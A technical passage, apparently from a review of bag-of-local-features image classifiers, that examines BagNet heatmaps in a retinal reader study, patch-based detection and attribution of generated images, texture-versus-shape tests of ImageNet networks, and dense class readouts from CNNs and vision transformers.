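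In the reader study, six ophthalmologists decided whether fundus images showed retinopathy. They did this first without help, then with the model's prediction and confidence, and finally with both of these plus up to twelve boxes around the windows with the most evidence. Each task had 60 images, 20 each of grades 0, 1 and 2, chosen so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them.

| Help given | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, healthy | Accuracy, mild | Time per image |
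| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.1% | 56.7% | 48.3% | 15.2 s |
| Prediction and confidence | 75.8% | 84.2% | 61.7% | 15.9 s |
| Prediction, confidence and boxes | 78.6% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. Adding the boxes to the prediction raised accuracy by a further 2.8 points overall and 11.7 points on mild cases, but even the larger gain was not statistically significant. A reader who copied the model would have scored 75%, which is within the confidence interval for readers with boxes (74.1% to 82.5%). Comparing the unaided score with the 66.7% a reader would have scored by answering "retinopathy" every time also gives some indication of how hard the images were.

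The effect on speed is more convincing. Boxes cut the time per image by 26% compared with the prediction alone, a highly significant difference. Practice alone is unlikely to explain this, because the second task took slightly longer than the first, but it could explain part of it if the readers did the tasks in the order listed.

Djoumessi and colleagues found no significant effect of the model's help on readers' accuracy when the model was wrong. This is weak reassurance, since it rests on 15 images per task. Three of the six readers also co-wrote the study, and two thirds of the images showed disease, far more than in ordinary screening.

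No reader saw boxes from a post-hoc method or boxes placed at random. The study therefore supports the claim that pointing to likely lesions saves time, but it does not show whether it matters to a doctor that the boxes come from an exact sum.

Results are less encouraging for a disease whose signs are less compact. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues combined BagNet-33 with ResNet-50 to diagnose distal myopathy, in which whole muscles or groups of muscles can look abnormal on a scan. Combining the networks improved accuracy, but an evaluation that included seven radiologists found that the maps still fell short in matching the anatomy and in usefulness. The maps came from the fused network, so the evaluation doesn't show how BagNet maps would perform alone.

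### Local traces of image generators

A small window can also be enough to detect images made by generative models, because generators leave traces in fine texture. Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020), in *What makes fake images detectable?*, proposed that these traces might also carry over from one generator to another. Two generators may get the overall structure of a face wrong in different ways, but small patches of hair or skin look much the same everywhere, so the errors in them may be similar too.

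They restricted the classifier to local evidence by cutting standard networks off after an early block and adding a 1×1 convolution that classifies each position as real or fake. Each position has its own loss, and the prediction for the image is the average of the softmax probabilities. They trained on faces from one generator, Progressive GAN, and tested on others. The table gives average precision, which measures how well the scores rank fake images above real ones. Random scores would get about 50% if there were equal numbers of real and fake images.

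| Network | StyleGAN | Glow | Gaussian mixture | StyleGAN2, different face collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xception, cut off after block 2 | 99.99 | 67.49 | 91.38 | 90.85 |
| Xception, complete | 99.75 | 55.85 | 40.98 | 74.33 |
| Complete network trained with blur and JPEG compression | 97.34 | 97.32 | 73.33 | 84.58 |

The shortened Xception did better than the complete one on every unfamiliar source. A complete network whose training also included blurred and compressed images did far better on Glow, so restricting the view was not the only way to get this benefit.

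A classifier that sees only small windows can still rely on misleading local clues. In an early experiment, the real and fake images were in different file formats, and the classifiers reached perfect average precision on several test sets by detecting the format. Chai and colleagues then passed the real images through the same resizing steps as the generator's training data and saved all the images in one lossless format.

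A generator can also be trained to hide its traces. Fine-tuning Progressive GAN to fool an already trained classifier reduced that classifier's accuracy from 100% to below 65%. Accuracy recovered when a new classifier was trained on the altered generator's images, and the new classifier relied less on backgrounds and more on facial features.

### A separate loss for every crop

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues described a detector that still computes a loss for each patch and averages the patches' probabilities, but crops the image into 64-pixel squares instead of truncating the network. They trained it on photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, then tested it on images from eight generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the average accuracy.

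| Training method | ResNet-50 | Xception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 75.06% | 79.42% |
| Crops, one loss per image | 72.40% | 80.19% |
| Crops from a shrunken image, one loss per crop | 85.21% | 85.43% |
| Crops, one loss per crop | 95.40% | 95.21% |

Cropping alone did little. The figures were much higher only when the loss was computed separately for each crop, which keeps easy crops from making up for poor ones. For ResNet-50, about half of the 20-point improvement over using the whole image remained when the image was first shrunk to the usual 224 pixels. The other half may come from fine detail that shrinking destroys.

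These numbers should be read with caution because the researchers report that they picked the 95.40% network for having the highest average on the test images, and that they could not reconstruct how they had picked many of the others. They conclude that the table does not establish the size or even the direction of the gain under a fair protocol. For one Xception model on another test set, two ways of choosing the saved version gave accuracies 3.3 points apart. Selection probably doesn't explain all of a 20-point gap, but only a clean rerun could show how much of it is real.

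The detector's accuracy also drops outside the benchmark's conditions. On a second benchmark with sixteen generators, JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of the Swin-T version from 93.43% to 80.71%. On Chameleon, a collection of high-quality generated images and real photographs, the best version correctly classified 96.63% of the photographs but only 37.58% of the generated images. A "real" label from this detector is therefore weak evidence that a high-quality image is a photograph.

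### Naming the generator

If generators leave different traces, it should also be possible to identify an image's generator from its patches. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) split each image into 64-pixel patches, trained a small network with a loss for each patch, and averaged the patch logits. On DRAGON, a collection of images made by 25 generators from the same prompts, the network identified the correct generator for 98.9% of images, compared with 62.0% for the best earlier method they tested. On OpenFake, which contains images from 27 generators collected under varied conditions, accuracy was 95.0%.

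The network's convolutional features have receptive fields even smaller than its patches. It has three 3×3 convolutions, each with a stride of 2, followed by global average pooling and a linear layer. By the recurrence for BagNets, the receptive field grows from 3 to 7 to 15 pixels. Everything after the convolutions is linear, so the logits for a patch and for the whole image are both averages over windows of 15 by 15 pixels, which in effect makes the network a small BagNet.

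This changes how to read their experiment on patch size, which used 20 generators and only 75 training images for each.

| Patch size (pixels) | Patches per image | Accuracy from one patch | Accuracy from all patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 1 | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| 256 | 16 | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| 128 | 64 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 64 | 256 | 86.9% | 98.6% |
| 16 | 4,096 | 69.8% | 96.3% |

The poor result for large patches is probably due to training rather than to seeing more of the image, much like the poor result for one loss per image in the September 2026 paper. Every network bases its features on 15-pixel windows, whatever the patch size. The patch size changes how many windows are averaged before the loss. With patches of 1,024 pixels, the network has 75 training examples per generator, compared with 19,200 for patches of 64 pixels. As patches shrink from 128 to 16 pixels, a single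 patch becomes less reliable because it contains fewer windows, but voting makes up for most of that. Livne and colleagues likewise conclude that smaller patches offer more votes, not a cleaner trace.

They also tested what the trace consists of. Accuracy stayed largely intact when they removed an image's coarse structure, which carries most of its visible content, but collapsed when they removed the fine detail. They then took the fine detail from one generator's image and added it to a real photograph, to another generator's image and to a plain grey field. The stronger they made the added detail, the more often the network classified the result as coming from the first generator. This still worked, though less well, when they cut the detail into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and shuffled them. The network must therefore rely largely on fine texture, regardless of its overall arrangement, as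 expected from its 15-pixel windows.

DRAGON uses one group of settings per generator, so part of the trace that the network recognises could come from those settings rather than from the generator itself. Livne and colleagues also did not test deliberate evasion, which worked against the face detectors of 2020.

### What a map of "fake" scores can show

Placing each patch's score at its position gives a map of where an image looks generated. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a map shows the classifier's decisions, not the true locations of artefacts. This is because every crop of a generated image is labelled "generated", whether or not it contains a visible flaw, so training does not teach the network to tell flawed regions from clean ones. A high score may come from compression or from the subject of the crop, and a low-scoring crop may contain a flaw the network has not learned to recognise.

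The heatmaps can also mislead, because Chai and colleagues stretched each one to run from 0 to 1. A map in which every patch had nearly the same score would still show strong contrasts. Their average maps highlight hair and background, where the classifier found useful evidence. They suggest that generators have trouble reproducing boundaries, such as those between hair and background. The skin in these images may still have contained errors.

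An ophthalmologist can check a retinal map by marking the lesions and counting how many highlighted windows contain one. A fully generated image can't be checked this way because every pixel in it is generated. Partly altered images allow something closer to this check. Chai and colleagues trained classifiers on videos in which a program had changed a person's expression, without marking which part of the frame it had altered. The most predictive patches lay within the face, mainly around the mouth. Adding a generator's fine detail to one known region of a photograph would be a stricter test, since the map should then highlight only that region.

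## Whether ordinary image networks also rely on local evidence

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, which are not limited to small windows and can combine evidence from across a whole photograph. They concluded that many networks trained on ImageNet follow "at least in part a similar bag-of-feature strategy". If they are right, a BagNet's class map is also a rough guide to how an ordinary network classifies an image. They warned that no single number can show how similar the strategies are, partly because there is no good measure of how different two networks are.

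### Correlated logits and shared errors

The simplest way to compare VGG-16 with the BagNets is to correlate their logits. VGG-16's logits have a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with BagNet-9's, 0.79 with BagNet-17's and 0.88 with BagNet-33's, where 1 means an exact rising linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. At 0.88, a linear formula applied to BagNet-33's logits would account for about 77% of the variance in VGG-16's.

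Any two accurate classifiers trained on the same labels should largely agree. Both will give a photograph of a tench high logits for fish and low logits for furniture, whether they use its scales or the outline of its body. The correlation also rises with the BagNets' accuracy, as expected if accuracy explains the agreement. A useful reference point would be the correlation between VGG-16 and a network that is as accurate as BagNet-33 but known to depend on overall shape. Brendel and Bethge treat the correlations as only a first hint.

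BagNet-33 and ordinary networks also tended to have low top-5 accuracy on the same ImageNet classes. This too is weak support for the view that ordinary networks rely on local evidence, because some classes, such as dog breeds, are hard for any classifier.

### Texturised images

Shuffling the windows of an image does not change a BagNet's prediction. Testing this on VGG-16 is difficult because its receptive fields overlap, so cutting up and rearranging a photograph creates new content at every seam. Brendel and Bethge instead used a texture-synthesis algorithm by Gatys and colleagues. It adjusts the pixels of a new image until certain statistics of its VGG features match those of the original. For features $k$ and $l$ in one layer, the statistic is

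$$G_{kl} = \sum_i F_k(i)\, F_l(i)$$

where $F_k(i)$ is the strength of feature $k$ at position $i$. The sum records how strongly two features occur together but not where. The resulting image has the fur, eyes and grass of the original in a jumbled layout.

VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% on the original images to 79.4% on the texturised ones. Brendel and Bethge write that people find the texturised images much harder, but they don't report human accuracy.

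The test favours VGG-16 because the algorithm changes the pixels until VGG features match, so the new image keeps the statistics that VGG layers compute. A fairer test would make the images with one network's features and show them to a network with different features. Brendel and Bethge could not repeat the test on the deeper networks because the synthesis is known to fail with ResNet and DenseNet features, for reasons that are not fully understood.

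The jumbled pieces may also be much larger than a BagNet's window. By the recurrence for receptive fields, a unit in VGG-16 covers a region 92 pixels across by the end of the fourth of its five groups of convolutions, and 196 by the end of the fifth. If the synthesis matched features that deep, a whole head could stay intact. The result shows that VGG-16 can classify most images without their original layout, but not that 33-pixel windows would be enough for it.

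### Do separated parts interact?

The next test measures directly whether a network adds up its evidence. Let $\ell(x)$ be the logit of a class for image $x$, and let each $\delta_i$ be a change to one small region. In a BagNet with windows of $q$ pixels, changes more than $q$ pixels apart satisfy

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

The drop in the logit when all the regions change at once equals the sum of the drops when they change one at a time, because no window overlaps more than one changed region.

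The earlier unit $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, which responds only to a fish and a hand together, violates the equation because the drops from removing each one separately add up to more than the drop from removing both. A unit that computes $\max(a, b)$ also violates it, but the separate drops add up to less than the joint drop because removing either one alone changes nothing.

Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour. The masks lay one square's width apart and covered about a quarter of the image. A 224-pixel image divided into 28-pixel squares has an 8 × 8 grid and 16 masks. They computed the correlation between the two sides of the equation for each network and square size.

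In VGG-16, image parts more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. These interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, so the evidence for a bag-of-features strategy is weakest for the networks that improved on VGG-16.

A high correlation does not mean that the equation holds, because the correlation would also be 1 if the joint drop were exactly half the sum of the separate drops in every image. The number of masks also falls as the squares grow, from 196 with 8-pixel squares to 16 with 28-pixel squares and 4 with 56-pixel squares. At 112 pixels there is only one mask, so both sides of the equation are equal for any network. Agreement may therefore improve at larger sizes partly because fewer masks can interact. Comparing different networks at the same size avoids this problem.

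### Masking the regions a BagNet highlights

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether the image regions that affect a BagNet's output affect other networks. They masked the 8 by 8 pixel patches with the highest values in a map and measured how much probability the tested network still assigned to its leading class. Masking 100 patches removes about 13% of a 224-pixel image.

The BagNets' maps were compared with four post-hoc methods applied to the tested network itself: gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT. The last two pass the class score back through the layers to the pixels. ε-LRP divides each unit's share of the score among its inputs, and DeepLIFT does the same for the difference between the image's score and a reference image's score. The table gives each tested network's average remaining probability after 100 patches were masked, so a lower number means the masked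 patches mattered more to the network.

| Map used for masking | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | 0.369 | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.589 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.515 |
| ε-LRP | 0.326 | 0.545 | 0.614 | 0.571 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.158 | 0.281 | 0.394 | 0.339 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
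| BagNet-33 | 0.193 | 0.291 | 0.393 | 0.359 |

On VGG-16, BagNet-17's map performs about as well as DeepLIFT, and BagNet-33's map does slightly worse than DeepLIFT. On the three deeper networks, every BagNet map does better than every post-hoc method, even though the BagNet maps use no information about the network being tested.

The table shows that the networks use evidence from the same regions, but not that they combine it in the same way. One network might add the evidence from a fish and a hand, while another responds only when both are present. Masking the fish would lower the score in both networks. Masking an area that a person had outlined around the fish would probably lower the probability too, although people don't recognise fish by averaging evidence from 576 windows. The BagNet maps may also look good partly because the post-hoc maps are poor, which deletion benchmarks could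 check.

The deeper networks kept more of their confidence after masking. Brendel and Bethge take this as a sign that these networks use larger spatial relationships. The networks could instead be better at using the local evidence in the remaining 87% of the image.

### Sufficient evidence and exclusive use

BagNet-33's accuracy shows that local evidence is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, but not that ResNet-50 uses only local evidence. A network with access to both details and outlines might use either or both. People, for example, can often recognise a cat from a patch of its face, but also from its silhouette.

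In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), including Brendel and Bethge, tested what a network can do without reliable local detail. They used a style-transfer program to replace the surface texture of each ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, while mostly preserving the large shapes. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent.

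| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on repainted images | Trained and tested on repainted images | Trained on repainted images, tested on photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

When both networks train on repainted images, ResNet-50's lead over BagNet-33 grows from 6.5 points to 30.1. ResNet-50 can therefore learn to use evidence that doesn't fit in a 33-by-33-pixel patch when the task requires it.

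Training on photographs evidently doesn't require a network to learn shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs scores only 16.4% on repainted images. The unfamiliar appearance of the paintings may partly explain the low score. But a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images faces an equally large change in appearance when tested on photographs, and it still scores 82.6%, since photographs contain the shapes it learned.

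### Texture against shape

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed them to people and to four convolutional networks, and counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers, AlexNet in 42.9%, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%. Training ResNet-50 on repainted images raised its share of shape answers to 81%.

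A network could depend heavily on local evidence without preferring texture. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, like fur or rows of bottles, but a 33-pixel window can also contain a small shape, such as a flamingo's beak.

Many researchers still accept the texture finding. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) calls texture bias "well-documented", and *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) treats it as a characteristic difference between these networks and human vision. One ResNet-50 in the 2025 study, whose training imitated the development of human sight, reached a shape share of 83%, compared with 88% for children aged four to six. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) found that standard networks mostly followed texture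 on images made from TinyImageNet in which shape and texture conflict, while networks trained with guidance from language followed shape more often. These results come from the same kind of test, so they share any faults it has.

One fault is that the texture usually covers the background as well as the object. This strongly affects a network that averages local evidence, because elephant skin fills every window while the cat's outline crosses only some. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture outside the object and found substantially higher shape scores across 86 networks. The networks had not changed, so part of the measured preference for texture came from the images. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' outlines, which may also have pushed them towards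 shape.

The images are also often hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in such images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. When convolutional networks could answer with any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, their top answer matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%. The usual score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how low these rates are. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

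### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) took 800 photographs in 16 categories and weakened one kind of information at a time, instead of using conflicting images. Cutting a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges weakens texture. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that twenty people and several networks kept. ViT, Swin and CLIP ViT are transformers, and CLIP learned from images paired with text.

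| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

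Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias, and that newer training can greatly reduce the dependence on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 support the conclusion about training, because they have the same architecture but differ by 34 points on the 6 × 6 shuffle. Most of the test photographs were among those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so they may contain unusually clear local evidence.

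The results contradict the claim about texture more than they contradict Brendel and Bethge. The basic ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy when 75-pixel tiles change places, so it rarely needs the overall layout. The 6 × 6 shuffle uses 37-pixel tiles, which are slightly wider than BagNet-33's windows. But with the window layout described earlier, only 16 of the 576 windows would lie entirely within one tile. The others would contain at least one seam, so a BagNet might lose much of its accuracy too. This shuffle therefore does not show that ResNet-50 needs more than a BagNet's windows.

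Comparing the effects of shape and texture is less reliable because the treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that a similar smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. We should therefore expect a larger loss from shuffling even if both cues matter equally. Stronger smoothing would not settle the question, since a box blur that reduced texture to 19% also reduced shape to 36%. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no filter isolates a cue completely.

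The human row shows why a small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that a cue is unimportant. People lose less than the basic ResNet-50 from both shuffles, so if the loss measured reliance, they would depend on shape less than the network does. More likely, people recognise the object from whatever remains. By contrast, *The Shape of Events* (2026) found that a network trained to favour shape lost more accuracy than its baseline as the shuffled tiles became smaller, and took this as further evidence that the network used shape.

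The features a network relies on also depend on its training images. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 depended more on texture when trained on aerial photographs and more on colour when trained on medical images. Reliance also varied between classes within ImageNet. The 6 × 6 shuffle reduced accuracy more than smoothing did for 88% of classes, but the network relied unusually little on local shape for classes such as zebra, stone wall and guacamole.

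Kim and colleagues instead made images that showed only a shape or only a texture. They scored a network by the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank of the correct class among all 1,000, so second place counts as 0.5. ResNet-50's texture preference, meaning texture's share of the two scores combined, was 0.77 on the older images and 0.49 on the new ones. Six large transformers from the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families all scored higher on shape than on texture on the new images.

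The 0.49 score compares how well ResNet-50 recognises each cue alone, whereas the 0.77 from the older test measures which cue determines its answer when both are present. Kim and colleagues also chose ten classes with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, so the balanced score partly reflects which classes they chose. Across convolutional networks, average top-1 accuracy was still higher on the texture images (63%) than on the shape images (46%).

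### The same patches in a different order

Doshi and colleagues devised a test that keeps the local evidence nearly fixed. They used an image generator to make sets of sixteen square pieces that show one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. A network gets credit for a pair of images only if it names both animals correctly. With nine possible animals, random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%.

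A classifier that scored each piece separately and averaged the results would give both images the same logits, so it could never get a pair right. A BagNet's logits can differ between the two images only because some of its windows cross the seams between pieces or cropping trims the outer pieces. The table gives the percentage of the 72 pairs that each network got right.

| Network | Training | Pairs correct |
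| --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet-9 | ImageNet labels | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | ImageNet labels | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 77.8% |

ResNet-50 got 12 pairs right and BagNet-33 got 4. ResNet-50 therefore seems to use the arrangement of parts in some images, unlike a pure bag of features, but it fails on five pairs out of six. The best networks came close to the human score. The supervised and SigLIP ViT-B/16 networks have similar ImageNet accuracy (76.35% and 74.96%), so neither accuracy nor the use of a transformer explains the gap between their scores. *When Models See Wholes*, a follow-up study, also reports that supervised networks of both kinds fail the test even when they are as accurate as networks that pass.

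The images look like black paintings on a grey background, which could put networks trained only on photographs at a disadvantage. Doshi and colleagues' comparison of feature vectors suggests that style is not the whole explanation. In ResNet-50, two images made from the same pieces had more similar features than two images of the same animal, even in the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, another network trained on images and text, two images of the same animal had the more similar features by the later layers. Testing all the networks on ordinary single-animal pictures in the same painted style would show how much of the gap between them is due to style.

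Doshi and colleagues also tested over what distance patches must exchange information. DINOv2 divides an image into a grid of 14-pixel patches, and its attention layers let each patch draw on all the others. When they let each patch in a middle layer draw only on patches one or two steps away, the score on the pairs dropped sharply. Blocking only the nearby patches made little difference. The supervised ViT-B/16 also has long-range connections, but limiting it to nearby patches had a smaller effect.

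## Class maps from networks whose patches see the whole image

In ResNet-50 and many transformers, each position can draw on most or all of the image, but the class scores can still be split over a grid as exactly as in a BagNet. Scoring each position and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first, provided the network ends with global average pooling followed by a linear layer, whatever the size of its receptive fields. On a 224-pixel image, ResNet-50 ends with a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors. Applying the trained classification layer to each vector gives 49 logits per class, which average to the image's logit. This dense readout needs no retraining.

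A dense readout is almost the same as a class activation map, a kind of heatmap that dates from 2016. A class activation map multiplies the feature vector at each position by the weights of one class, $w_c \cdot f_i$, and leaves out the constant $b_c$, so the two maps differ by $b_c$ in every cell. Grad-CAM also gives the same pattern on such a network, except that its scale is different and it leaves out negative values. The derivative of the logit with respect to each feature vector is $w_c/N$, so Grad-CAM's weights are the class weights divided by $N$.

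A class activation map requires the user to pick a class first. Karjauv instead computes the maps for all classes together and labels each cell with its highest-scoring class. On one photograph, this labels the spider "garden spider" and the web around it "spider web".

### Exact over positions, not over the image

The dense readout gives the exact contribution of each grid position, but not the contribution of the part of the image at that position. ResNet-50's receptive field is 427 pixels wide and extends 213 pixels to either side of its centre, so even a cell at the edge of the grid can depend on nearly all of a 224-pixel image.

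When each position can see the whole image, a network's class maps can change without changing its predictions. Suppose a network has four final positions with "goldfinch" logits of 9, 1, 1 and 1, and the bird is at the first. The image's goldfinch logit is their average, 3. Now add a layer before the pooling that replaces each feature vector $f_i$ with $2\bar{f} - f_i$, where $\bar{f}$ is the average over all positions. The new vectors still average to $\bar{f}$, so every image's logits stay the same for every class. But the goldfinch map changes to −3, 5, 5 and 5, which puts all the positive evidence on the background. Replacing each vector with $\bar{f}$ instead would make the map flat, also without changing any prediction.

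All three maps decompose the same logit exactly. A BagNet cannot contain such a layer, because computing $\bar{f}$ requires information from the whole image and each BagNet feature vector depends on one window.

Nobody would add this layer on purpose, but transformers have the means to do something similar. A vision transformer cuts the image into separate squares and turns each into a patch token, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer then updates every token with a weighted sum over all of them:

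$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_j A_{ij} V x_j$$

The network computes the weights $A_{ij}$ from the tokens themselves, and $V$ is a learned matrix. After several layers of this token mixing, the token at a patch of sky may contain a lot of information about the bird. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an extreme form, in which some patch tokens lose their local content because the model reuses them to store information about the whole image.

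*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) lists two standard ways to get one prediction from a network's tokens. The first averages the patch tokens, and the dense readout is exact if a linear layer follows. The second carries an additional class token through all the layers and classifies from that token alone, so there is no average to split into patch contributions.

### How often the correct class appears on the grid

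Karjauv tested five ImageNet classifiers that use average pooling, all with 7 × 7 grids. EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional, Swin-B is a transformer, and MaxViT-B combines convolutions with attention. ImageNet's validation images have boxes around the labelled objects, and any cell that touched a box counted as an object cell. In the table, "hit" means the correct class has the highest logit in at least one cell of the given kind. All figures are percentages.

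| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Hit on the object | Object cells with the correct class | Hit in the background | Hit in the background, object hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 78.4 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 33.7 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.7 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 58.3 | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin-B | 83.1 | 96.4 | 94.2 | 75.2 | 89.2 | 35.8 |
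| MaxViT-B | 84.7 | 96.9 | 94.8 | 77.3 | 90.3 | 37.9 |

For every network, the correct class appears somewhere on the object in more than 93% of images, well above the top-1 accuracy. Karjauv takes this as a sign that averaging hides local evidence the network has found.

However, a hit requires only one correct cell, so a grid allows up to 49 guesses, while the ordinary prediction allows one. Karjauv gives no chance baseline. If each cell's top class were chosen at random from the 1,000 classes, the correct one would appear in 4.8% of grids, but real cells tend to show plausible classes, so this baseline is too low. A fairer comparison would count the different classes on each grid and check whether the correct class is among that many of the top pooled logits. In all five networks, the correct class is among the top five pooled logits slightly more often than it appears in the object cells.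 So on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the hit rate is no evidence that the grid contains anything the pooled logits lack.

The evidence is better on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead standard classifiers. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy there is 7.2%, but the correct class scores highest in at least one grid cell in 38.9% of images. The top five classes from the pooled logits include the correct one in 24.8% of images. However, the cells may have many more than five different top classes between them, and ImageNet-A has no bounding boxes, so a matching cell counts wherever it lies in the image.

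The share of object cells with the correct class is a stricter measure, because extra guesses don't raise it. For ResNet-50 it is only 33.7%. Some of the wrong cells may contain little of the object, since a box includes background in its corners and a cell counts as an object cell if even one of its pixels touches the box.

An experiment with artificial images avoids most of these problems. Karjauv drew scenes with three to five geometric shapes from 20 classes and trained a ResNet-18 on one label per scene, chosen at random from the shapes present. The random labels limited image-level accuracy to about 26%, which the network reached. But on the grid, it gave a correct class in 94% of the cells that contained a shape. Guessing would succeed about 5% of the time for a cell with one shape. A network with large receptive fields can therefore learn to keep evidence near its source without location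 labels.

A small transformer trained on the same scenes reached 63%, then fell to 35.5% as training went on. Karjauv attributes the lower figure to a training recipe that was not tuned for transformers and doesn't treat the result as a comparison of architectures.

### Hiding the object

The last two columns of the table measure token mixing more directly. For Swin-B and MaxViT-B, the correct class scores highest in at least one background cell in about 90% of images. Karjauv then covered everything inside the boxes and ran the networks again. Those rates fell to 36% and 38%, although the background pixels had not changed. In a BagNet, covering the object would not change the logits of any window outside the covered area. In more than half of the images, then, these two networks had labelled some background cell with the object's class only because the object was visible elsewhere.

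Hiding the background instead made almost no difference to the object cells. In Swin-B, the share of them classified correctly went from 75.2% to 76.0%. The object cells evidently get their class mainly from the object, while the background cells get theirs from elsewhere in the image.

The hits that remain when the object is hidden are probably partly due to context. With the ball covered, MaxViT-B still had a background hit in 98% of basketball images, often in cells on players or the court. Empty cells add to the problem because even a patch of sky must be given a label. Discarding cells with weak scores helped only a little. One such filter lowered ConvNeXt-B's background hits from 55.2% to 45.4% but also reduced correct object cells by 4.2 points.

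For some classes in ResNet-50, covering the object made the correct class appear more often in the background. The rate for tench rose from 32.7% to 55.1%. The anglers' fingers, which remain visible if they lie outside the box, may explain this, but a check on another class suggests that the cover itself could also be a cause. In a photograph of a garden spider, covering the spider changed some nearby cells from "spider web" to "garden spider". Karjauv used an image generator to remove the spider completely, and those cells went back to "spider web". Covering the same area of the spider-free picture turned them into "garden spider" again.

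The cover itself caused the change, at least in this one photograph, and its colour made no difference. The receptive fields of the nearby cells include the edge of the covered area, so the test changes their input. The same problem may affect the figures for Swin-B and MaxViT-B, though it is unlikely to explain all of a drop of more than 50 points.

### Scores for tokens the classifier never averages

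Researchers often make similar maps for networks that don't end in an average and a linear layer, but the values in these maps aren't guaranteed to average to the class score. Karjauv trained a ResNet-18 with three layers after the pooling instead of one, and made the map by applying all three at each position. Accuracy rose from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of object cells with the correct class fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. One possible reason is that the extra layers respond to combinations of features that occur together only after pooling.

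Transformers with a class token are more common. The usual method, sometimes called token decoding, applies the classification layer to each patch token as if it were the class token. This worked well for the ViT-B/16 that Karjauv tested, where 72.7% of object cells had the correct class.

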